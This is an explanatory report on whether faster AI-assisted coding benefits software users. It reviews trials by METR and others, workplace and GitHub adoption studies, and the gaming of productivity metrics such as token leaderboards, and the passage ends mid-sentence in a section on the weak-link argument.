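# Does faster AI-assisted software production benefit users, or only add low-quality output?

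## From code to benefit: what the question asks

AI coding tools write, change and test computer code when a person starts typing or asks for something. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large bodies of text and code and generate similar material. Since 2022 the tools have gone from finishing a developer's line to taking on whole tasks, and people who never learned to program can now make working software with them. Writing code takes much less time and effort than it did, and people write far more of it. This does not necessarily benefit the users of software, because much has to happen before new code makes anyone's work easier.

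### How a change to a program reaches its users

Suppose a company sells a booking program to hair salons. Salon owners complain that customers forget their appointments, so the company decides to add text-message reminders. Someone records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared task list. A developer then opens a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and saves progress there in commits. A commit is a set of related changes with a short description, and the developer can reverse it later if it was a mistake.

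Once the reminders seem to work, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the changes into the main code. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting platform GitHub, explains that this step lets colleagues discuss the changes line by line and catch problems before they reach the main code. This reading by colleagues is called review, and automated tests can run at the same point. A reviewer might notice, for example, that customers in another time zone would get their reminders at three in the morning. The developer fixes that, the reviewer approves the changes, and the developer merges them into the main code.

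No salon has reminders yet, because the company has not released the merged code. GitHub's *About releases* defines a release as a version of the software packaged for other people to download and use. One release may contain a single commit or several hundred, so the number of commits can differ greatly from the number of releases.

In the economics paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat software production as a hierarchy that runs from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each step up takes its own effort in design, coordination and checking, which partly explains why they find that releases rise far less than code does when developers adopt AI.

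### Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents

The same paper sorts AI coding tools by how much they do before a person steps in. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, and the developer still decides on every line. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to reach wide use, launched in June 2022.

Interactive agents spread from early 2025. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits several files, runs the code, checks the test results and tries again while the developer watches and approves the changes. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents. Their "async" agents are autonomous agents, which work on a task while the developer does something else. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and the agent works on a remote computer, where it finds and changes the relevant code,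 runs tests and opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

The last two overlap. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can work in either way, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they supervise it.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, with little or no reading of the code. Someone who works this way may have no branch, pull request or reviewer, in which case a customer is the first to discover a fault such as reminders sent at three in the morning.

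### Output and outcome

Output is what producers make, counted in lines of code, commits, pull requests, releases or apps. An outcome is a change in what users get, such as time saved, fewer failures, or money or health gained or lost. In the salon case, the reminder feature is output, and a fall in missed appointments is an outcome.

People in software distinguished output from outcomes well before AI tools arrived. Fowler (2020), a long-standing writer on software development, illustrates the difference in *Outcome Over Output* with a shopping website. The team's output might be the number of new features in a quarter or faster page loads, while an outcome would be higher sales or fewer calls to customer support. Fowler argues that unused features are worse than wasted effort because they add code and make the next feature harder to build.

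In this example, faster loading could also count as an outcome, since a shopper who waits less for a page has arguably gained something. Higher sales are a gain to the shop, but they may mean either that shoppers find what they want more easily or that the site has become better at pushing them into purchases they regret. An outcome is always an outcome for someone in particular, and the shop that pays for the software is not the same party as the people who use it.

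People count output mostly because it is easy. A count of pull requests is a proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. In *First Principles First*, the programmer Kent Beck describes a chain from effort to output to outcome to impact, where impact is the producer's profit. He observes that the early links are the easiest to measure and also the easiest to game, since anyone whose employer judges them on lines of code can produce as many as they like. He calls the percentage of code that a language model generated "a terrible target". Coding agents make it almost effortless to pad a line count.

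Even a sensible proxy can become unreliable once people have a stake in it. In Beck and Orosz's *Measuring developer productivity*, Beck recalls that Facebook began surveying its developers about how their work was going, and for about a year the answers were useful. Then the company reduced them to a single score, which became part of performance reviews and later a goal. Eventually managers were offering good reviews in exchange for fives, and the company knew less about its developers' work than it had before the surveys.

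It is hard to tell what caused an outcome. Fowler imagines a company that uses software to track the quality of goods in its supply chain. If customers return fewer faulty items, the cause may be the software, the quality inspectors, or a separate effort to buy better raw materials. Fowler argues that this difficulty is no reason to measure the wrong thing. He is right, but AI's effect on users is still hard to determine, because the AI tool is several steps further removed from the outcome than the software is.

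### The chain from code to benefit

The steps, in order, are code written, release shipped, product used, benefit to users, and cost to others. A gain at one step may not reach the next. The reminder code may sit in an unreviewed pull request for months. If it ships, the salons may never find the setting that turns reminders on. If they do turn them on, they may still have as many no-shows as before, because the customers who miss appointments are the ones who ignore text messages.

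Use and benefit need separate links for that last reason. Beck defines an outcome as a change in customers' behaviour, which is much easier to observe than benefit. But people open some programs every day because their employer requires it, and they spend longer in a badly designed program than in a good one, so heavy use is only a proxy for benefit.

Burdens on others come last in the list, but they can arise at any point. If a receptionist mistypes someone's phone number, a stranger gets that person's reminders. Before anything ships, a volunteer who maintains a free program may have to read a pull request that nobody needed.

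### Internal and external quality

Two programs can look the same to a user even when their code is very different. In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, Fowler (2019) imagines two apps that predict flight delays, with equally elegant screens and hardly any defects. One has tidy code and costs $10, while the other has tangled code and costs $6. A traveller would seem to have no reason to pay the extra $4.

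The traveller can perceive external quality, which is how well the program works, including its correctness, speed, uptime and security, but can't see internal quality, which is how easy the code is to understand and change. Fowler answers the puzzle by looking at the months after the purchase. Developers spend most of their time modifying existing code, which they must first understand. The tidy app gains a feature every week, while the developer of the tangled one struggles to release a single feature and makes more mistakes, some of which reach users as defects. In time the customers leave for the tidy app, even at a higher price.

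Poor internal quality therefore does reach users, but late and indirectly, so a judgement made on release day will miss it. The length of the delay is uncertain. Fowler's estimate that bad code slows a team down within weeks comes from asking skilled developers, and Fowler says nobody has a good way to measure the functionality a team delivers. The estimate also dates from a time when people did nearly all the reading and changing of code. Agents might cope with tangled code more easily than people do, or they might tangle it faster than anyone can sort it out. Internal quality hardly matters for a script that somebody needs for one afternoon, because nobody will change it later.

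### Net social benefit

To compare gains at one end of the chain with costs at the other, one needs a common sum. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its official guidance on appraising public spending, subtracts social costs from social benefits and does so for society as a whole, whoever happens to run the project. It stops at UK residents, a limit that makes little sense for software that people download anywhere. For software the sum looks like this:

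Net social benefit = value to users + producers' profit − production cost not already counted in profit − harm to others

"Value to users" here is consumer surplus, meaning what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. A salon that would pay up to £90 a year for reminders and gets them for £20 has a surplus of £70. The subtraction prevents double counting, since the same £20 shows up again in the company's profit. Write W for what the product is worth to users, P for what they pay, C for the costs the producer pays, U for production costs that nobody pays for, and H for harm to others:

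(W − P) + (P − C) − U − H = W − C − U − H

The price drops out because it affects how users and producers share the gain but not the size of the gain. However, W would be lower if the price were so high that some salons went without the software. U covers things like a volunteer's unpaid evenings. H covers negative externalities, which are harms to people who took no part in the decision.

Two practices in the *Green Book* apply well here. It counts costs over the whole life of a project, including maintenance and, for IT service contracts, the cost of moving to another system at the end. It also includes "business as usual" in every comparison as the benchmark. For software, that means measuring value against what users would have had otherwise. An app that replaces an equally good free one adds almost no value, however many people install it.

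Suppose the salon company ships its reminders in one release. In the same year, another producer uses AI agents to make ten small phone apps and releases each once. The apps cost only £1,000 each to build. A friend tests them unpaid, spending 40 hours valued at £15 each. One app leaks its users' address books, and people who never installed it lose a total of 200 hours to nuisance calls.

| Over one year | One release (reminders) | Ten releases (small apps) |
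|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 salons | 300 people in all |
| Worth to users (W) | £180,000 | £3,000 |
| Users pay (P) | £40,000 | £1,200 |
| Consumer surplus (W − P) | £140,000 | £1,800 |
| Producer's paid costs (C) | £25,000 | £10,000 |
| Profit (P − C) | £15,000 | −£8,800 |
| Unpaid work (U) | £0 | £600 |
| Harm to others (H) | £0 | £3,000 |
| **Net social benefit** | **£155,000** | **−£10,600** |

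The second producer made ten releases to the first's one, but that count would be the same whether its apps benefited users more or less than the reminders did. If each small app had met a need worth £100 apiece for 250 people, the ten together would have delivered a benefit of £236,400 after counting the leak, well ahead of the reminders.

### Two positions

People disagree, roughly, about those two versions of the ten small apps. On one view, cheaper software means that more needs get met. The writer and programmer Paul Ford argued this in the New York Times in February 2026. *The A.I. Disruption Is Actually Here, and It's Not Terrible* (Mill, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Ford says he believes there are "millions, maybe billions, of software products that don't exist but should". People want them for their jobs but cannot find the budget, so they make do with spreadsheets. His examples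 are a friend at an immigration nonprofit who clicks through many screens to produce a report, and small businesses that run on email and lose orders.

People build a program only if it is worth more than it costs. A tool that saves one administrator two hours a month is worth perhaps £360 a year at £15 an hour, which would not justify paying a developer £5,000 but easily justifies an afternoon's work and a small subscription. As the cost of building software falls, more such tools become worth building. Ford, quoted by Willison (2026), reports finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer. Andrej Karpathy likewise describes taking on projects that were not worth the effort before, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

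The opposing view is that writing code rarely held back useful software. Two practitioners writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, in 2026 say the obstacles were product decisions, design reviews, testing, compliance, infrastructure and release processes. Faster coding then leaves more half-finished work waiting on the same steps. They grant that some of the extra work AI makes possible is valuable, such as prototypes that inform a decision. But some of it had been left undone because it was not important enough. Building it now takes almost no effort, while reviewing, testing and maintaining it take as much as before. Fowler's complaint about unused features is consistent with this view.

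A similar doubt applies to demand. The writer Jasmine Sun, whom Willison (2026) quoted in January, thinks that a friend who could instantly create any app would be unable to think of one, because "most people's problems are not software-shaped". Sun adds that most people would not notice even when their problems are software-shaped. That second remark partly supports Ford, since it implies that people lack useful programs they haven't thought to ask for.

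Much of the dispute depends on which software one has in mind. At a large company with a compliance department and a queue of pull requests, the O'Reilly account is very plausible. The immigration nonprofit had nobody to write its software and never had a queue, so cheaper code removes its main obstacle. Another of Ford's examples, a doctor who loses time with patients to the hospital's electronic records system, fits the optimistic case less well. The doctor already has software, and it may stay bad because of how hospitals buy and replace such systems, which cheap code does little to change.

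### Faster and better

The claim that AI makes software faster to produce and the claim that it makes software better for users need separate evidence. Testing for speed requires comparing how long similar work takes, through to release, with and without the tool. To test whether users benefit, researchers need to compare what users get with the tool to what they would have got without it.

Faster production can benefit users directly by giving them software sooner. If the salons get their reminders two months early, they gain £30,000, because the reminders are worth £180,000 a year to them. If the developer finishes two months early but the code is still released on the scheduled date, the salons gain nothing from the time saved. A team may also spend the hours that AI saves on more testing and release on the original date with fewer faults. Users would benefit, but a study that only timed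 the work would record no gain.

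## Measuring speed: trials, counts and what they leave out

Current AI tools probably help developers finish their work faster, but nobody knows by how much. Trials are the best way to measure the effect, but they stopped working in late 2025, when many developers refused to work without the tools. The large figures that companies quote mostly come from counts of lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone working faster.

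### Trials of autocomplete

The most direct test is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers decide by chance who may use the tool, or on which tasks. This makes the two groups similar in other respects, so a consistent difference between them can be attributed to the tool. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early, widely quoted trial. Programmers had an incentive to quickly write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time, making them more than twice as fast. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), the trial took place in spring 2022 with 95 professional programmers, and the share who completed the task did not differ significantly between the groups.

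That is good evidence about one small task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a very basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code language models learned from. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that GitHub's researchers produced the figure. Every later study of a broader population has found a smaller effect. A randomised trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found developers about 21% faster, again on a task the researchers had set.

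Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a random subset of developers access to Copilot before everyone else. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

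This study counts each pull request as a completed task, but developers decide how much work to put in one. Becker and colleagues raise this second objection against field experiments in general. With AI, a developer may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one piece of work into several pull requests, which raises the count without changing the amount of work.

### METR's 2025 trial

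Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The tasks took two hours on average. The developers had worked on the projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

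For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025. The developer submitted a pull request, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how many hours the task took.

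Because the list of tasks existed before the coin flip, it made no difference how many lines or pull requests a developer used to finish one. The researchers compared only time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

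Only sixteen developers took part, and they timed themselves, although screen recordings let the researchers check whether they kept to the rules. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not, and couldn't settle the rest. They stressed that AI might well help in other settings, and that later models might help in this one. The developers used models that are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is almost no guide to how fast people work today. The gap of nearly 40 points between what the developers believed and their measured times still matters, because so much of the newer evidence consists of what developers believe.

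### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks in total. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both intervals include no effect.

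METR considers these figures unreliable and likely to understate the speed-up. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves and for $50 an hour, so the trial lost the people who expected most from the tools. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

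METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to take part. Time measurements became unreliable too, because if an agent works on one bug for forty minutes while the developer fixes another, it is unclear which bug that time belongs to.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its own data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals to work without AI are also some evidence, because developers who refuse give up pay, while those who answer a survey give up nothing. But developers may also refuse because working without AI has become tedious, and tedious work is not always slower.

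METR has listed several possible remedies, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid trials would persuade more people to follow the rules. Setting the same task for everyone would stop developers from picking tasks, but would bring back the artificial conditions of the Copilot trial. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more people would decline to take part.

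### Evidence from workplaces and public code

Without a usable trial, researchers have to compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, or the same people at different times. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, made both comparisons at Microsoft, which gave its engineers two interactive agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They used the records of engineers who never used either agent to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October, and found no effect. The gain had not clearly faded after four months, whereas a study of Cursor in open-source projects found that an early gain had disappeared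 by the third month.

Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete and chat, so the 24% came on top of any gains from those tools. But the adopters chose to use the agents, and may have differed from other engineers in ways the method missed. When the researchers compared each engineer's own weeks, they found that engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use, and 15% more in weeks with three. Weeks of easy, code-heavy work would produce the same pattern, and the researchers don't treat this result as proof that the agents caused the increase. They also disclose that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

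The largest study outside companies, *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), examined more than 30 million commits to public code by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that developers in the United States contribute. Commits do not usually record whether AI wrote the code, so the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell AI-written functions from human ones. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, they made the training examples by taking functions that people had certainly written, having one language model describe each in English, and having another write a new function from the description.

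Comparing each developer's output at different levels of AI use, the *Science* paper estimates that the tools raised contributions by 3.6%. AI wrote more than a quarter of the code, so most of what it wrote presumably replaced code that people would otherwise have typed. The share of code that AI writes, a figure that companies like to announce, is therefore a poor guide even to how much extra code there is. Daniotti and colleagues caution that the method behind the 3.6% estimate is not well suited to proving causes. For example, someone who starts a new project may both use more AI and commit more often.

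The *Science* paper finds gains for experienced developers and no significant gain for beginners, the reverse of what Cui and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures and tools, which may explain the disagreement, but neither result supports a general rule about who benefits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who matched 100,000 developers, also found that the size of the effect depends heavily on what one counts.

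### How counts rise when the work does not

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and related matters, of which a typical study uses five. Two studies that report "productivity" may therefore have measured different things, and some of the measures are easy to inflate. Wittig and Mailach conclude that AI coding assistants can support productivity but that no simple answer holds across contexts.

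Lines of code are the worst of the counts used to measure speed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, looked at the ten developers in the 2025 trial who had done tasks both with AI allowed and without it. Their finished pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. If that ratio held across the whole trial, the developers would have written about 50% more lines per hour (1.83 ÷ 1.19) while taking 19% longer to do the work.

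Kwa's main subject is a much larger number. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Researchers at an AI company also read, plan, write and discuss, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa estimates the difference with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

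Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

If the amount of code grows by a factor M and the amount of everything else stays the same, the value of the research grows by M^β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If researchers spent half of their time on coding and now produce 8 times as much code, the value grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which expresses how easily code can replace the other work, is exactly 1. Kwa tried other values, and the answer hardly moved:

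| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in research value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1.0 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2.0 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Researchers could produce eight times as much code by working at very high speed for a little time or at moderate speed for a lot of time, and the total is nearly the same either way. But all three rows depend on the assumptions that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI and that researchers write the extra code because it is the best use of their time.

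Both assumptions may be wrong. If each task now takes 1.83 times as many lines, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold and the growth in value to about 2.1-fold. AI also leads people to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, and people may write more of it than they should because it is fun. Kwa still thinks the value of a researcher's work at Anthropic more than doubled, but says others at METR disagree.

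METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the pace could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. This is better evidence than a line count because it concerns what the models can do, but it is mostly about tasks with clear answers. It also comes from AI research, where more computing power contributes to progress, so the same speedup can't be assumed at a company that makes booking software.

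Long-winded code does not inflate counts of commits and pull requests, but these counts depend on how people divide their work. A developer can put the salon reminders into one pull request, or use one for the message text, one for the timing and one for the settings page. Splitting the work may be sensible, because smaller pull requests are easier to review, but it triples the count while the salons get the same reminders. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent ones and that their study may have missed drawbacks such as added complexity.

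These weaknesses carry over when someone converts a count into money. In their 2025 preprint, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI raised commits by 2.4%. They multiplied this by their estimate of annual US spending on coding wages, $400–600 billion, to get $9.6–14.4 billion a year. In doing so, they treated 2.4% more commits as 2.4% more value. They note that they did not account for extra code being worth less as its supply grows.

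### Felt speed and measured speed

Surveys ask developers how much faster they work instead of counting their output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say surveys are the most common source of evidence on the subject, but METR's 2025 trial gives reason to distrust them. METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed and timed the same developers.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. It asked them separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more worthwhile work they got done). The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

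Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR (2026) also tried to estimate time saved from records of what people asked their agents to do. It found that for seven of its technical staff in January 2026, work done with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. People give agents the tasks that agents do well, so the measurement leaves out the parts of the job where AI helps little.

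### When a measure becomes a target

Counts that already mislead by accident become less reliable when someone's job depends on them. Goodhart's law, as quoted in Fortune (2026), is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several large technology companies illustrated this in 2026 by tracking how many tokens their employees used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token.

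At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use, and their total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote Fortune's calculation that the highest-ranked person could have cost the company more than $1.4 million that month. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had told staff "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, and that some left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. At Amazon, managers said token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed their managers were watching it anyway.

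Microsoft had a leaderboard too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes vice-presidents in the top 20 who spent much of their day in meetings and rarely wrote code. One engineer there admitted using tokens just to avoid being seen as using too few.

According to IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?*, the practice, called tokenmaxxing, peaked in spring 2026 and then declined. Amazon retired its leaderboard, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." By July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Amazon and Meta had dropped their tracking after employees set agents to useless tasks, and that Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months. Meta's case is less clear-cut, because the notice closing its leaderboard cited a leak of the leaderboard's data, and Meta says an employee took it down without being asked.

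Tokens are an even weaker proxy than lines of code. They measure what production uses up, so treating a high count as an achievement rewards waste. The leaderboards were defensible at first as a way to get reluctant people to try a new tool. Ankit Jain of The Hangar, quoted in LeadDev, thinks companies went wrong when they began judging performance by a measure meant for beginners.

Volume targets can also leave users worse off. DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, warns that people with such targets may accept poor AI-generated code without reviewing it properly. It has also heard of developers keeping their best techniques from colleagues to stay ahead on a leaderboard, which would slow everyone else down.

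### Time saved and value gained

Even if a company knew exactly how long every task took with AI and how long it would have taken without, it would still not know how much it had gained, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) works through an example in a note on this shift.

An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day evenly, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each. The old day's work would now take six hours, so measured on the old tasks the engineer is 33% more productive (8 ÷ 6). The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so measured on the new tasks the gain is 50% (12 ÷ 8).

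The gain in value lies somewhere between. The old tasks leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well, and the new tasks include work that wasn't worth the trouble at the old price. To get an exact figure one has to say how much the engineer values each kind of work. METR uses the square root of documents times pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gap between the measures widens quickly as AI improves:

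| Measure of the gain | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value | +41% | +124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | +50% | +200% |

With today's agents the gap can be very large. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. If the salon company's developer has an agent build an animated map of every appointment in the country, a job that once took a month might take an afternoon. The speed-up is real, but the company had never wanted the map enough to pay for a month's work, so the map is worth less than that and may be worth almost nothing. METR's ordering of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task and choose their work accordingly. METR's own 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that assumption.

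Even exact timing would not measure quality. Some participants in METR's second trial said that using AI changed the result of the same task, for example the number of tests or the amount of documentation. Two pull requests that each took an hour count the same in a study of speed, even if one later fails under heavy traffic.

These calculations also don't measure value to users. METR's survey defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". A manager at the salon company may value a feature that makes subscriptions harder to cancel, and AI may well have halved the time needed to build it. In a survey like METR's that would count as a gain, though the salon owners would be worse off.

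## Why much more code becomes only a little more released software

Developers who start using AI agents write several times as much code but take part in only about a fifth more releases, and some of that rise may have nothing to do with AI. The pattern is similar but smaller in companies, where engineers write 30% to 44% more code and finish, at best, a little more of the work on their task lists. Much of the extra code waits for people to check it, combine it with other work and decide whether to ship it.

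### Pairing adopters with developers from a year earlier

The most detailed evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who measured developers' output at every stage from lines of code to releases. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they identify AI tool users mostly by the traces the tools leave in public GitHub projects. Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, Codex starts its branch names with "codex/", and GitHub's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account. For Copilot, they used confidential Microsoft records.

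A fair comparison for these users is hard to find because people often take up a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, when they would have written more code anyway. Developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 are a poor comparison group, since many of them used it privately and the rest may have been less active for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active one year earlier. For example, a developer who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025 would be paired with one who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never adopted any of the tools. From the candidates, they picked the developer with the closest number of commits over the previous eleven weeks. A Copilot subscription can start on a day without any coding, so for Copilot they required both partners to have a commit and a pull request in the matching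 week.

They then divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average over the eleven weeks before adoption, and compared the partners:

Effect = average of (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average − partner's output ÷ partner's earlier average)

Their main figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because in the first few weeks people experiment and activity jumps.

This method averages individual percentage gains, and that average can differ greatly from the growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%, from 101 commits to 112.

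### The fall from code to releases

For interactive agents, the effect shrinks at every stage. The table also includes Docker, a non-AI tool that the researchers used as a check.

| Change after adoption (weeks 21–30) | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +23% |
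| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +12% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together lead to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, their paper now covers more than 500,000 developers, and the three estimates are now 240%, 80% and 30%. If so, the estimate for commits has risen considerably while the one for releases has stayed the same.

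Releases rose by 20% on average, but the increase varied widely by tool. It was 38% among people who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, 29% for Claude Code, 1% for Copilot's agent mode and 0.2% for Codex, even though Codex users were changing almost nine times as many lines of code as before. The tools may differ in how much they help, or they may attract different people. For example, Claude Code mostly runs from a command line, which may appeal to more skilled developers. The study can't separate these explanations.

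The gains also went mostly to developers who had been producing little. The 10% who had released least before adopting an agent released 59% more afterward, while the 10% who had released most showed no gain (−0.7%). Lines of code followed the same pattern, falling 3% among the developers who had changed the most lines. Since the busiest developers account for a large share of releases, total releases among adopters probably rose by much less than 20%.

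However, the method may understate the increase in releases. The researchers couldn't divide by an earlier average of zero, so they left out anyone without a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, which left about 14,000 of roughly 121,000 cases. The release figure therefore excludes people who had never shipped a program until an agent made it possible, and the 741% and 20% figures describe somewhat different groups of people.

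### Checks with GitHub Pro and Docker

Even with the pairing, a burst of enthusiasm could look like the effect of a tool. To find out how large that error could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that adds collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. The researchers detect Docker users from a settings file in their projects, much as they detect Claude Code users.

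Activity spiked when people started using GitHub Pro or Docker, but the spike faded within about five weeks. The commits of GitHub Pro subscribers settled at a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change, and those of Docker users settled 23% higher. Because Docker itself may make people more productive, the researchers treat 23% as the most that enthusiasm alone could add. Interactive agents raise commits by about 86% even after all of that is subtracted.

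The same subtraction leaves much less of the effect on releases. Docker users released 12.4% more and agent users 20.3% more, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The combined standard error is about 5.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For Claude Code the difference is about 17 points, with a standard error of 7.6, which is more convincing. The study gives strong evidence that agents increase commits, but much weaker evidence that they increase releases.

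Lines of code rose by about 180% for both Docker and GitHub Pro, so a large rise in that count is weak evidence about any particular tool. Headlines that compare 741% with 20% therefore exaggerate the contrast. The drop from 109% more commits to 20% more releases is a fairer summary, but it may also be somewhat overstated, because developers with agents may split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues point out that the average number of lines per commit did not fall, but that could still happen with smaller commits if the code became more verbose.

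### The weak-link argument

A program needs several kinds of work, and more of one kind can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an agent writes the salon company's text-message reminders in an afternoon instead of two weeks. Someone still has to decide on the wording, check that messages go out at a sensible hour, find out whether the law requires customers' consent, and fit the feature into the next release. If those steps take three weeks, the whole job drops from five weeks to a little over three, and it would still take three weeks if writing the code took no time.

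Economists call this the weak-link argument. Demirer and colleagues apply it to each stage of software production in turn, using a standard formula for combining two inputs:

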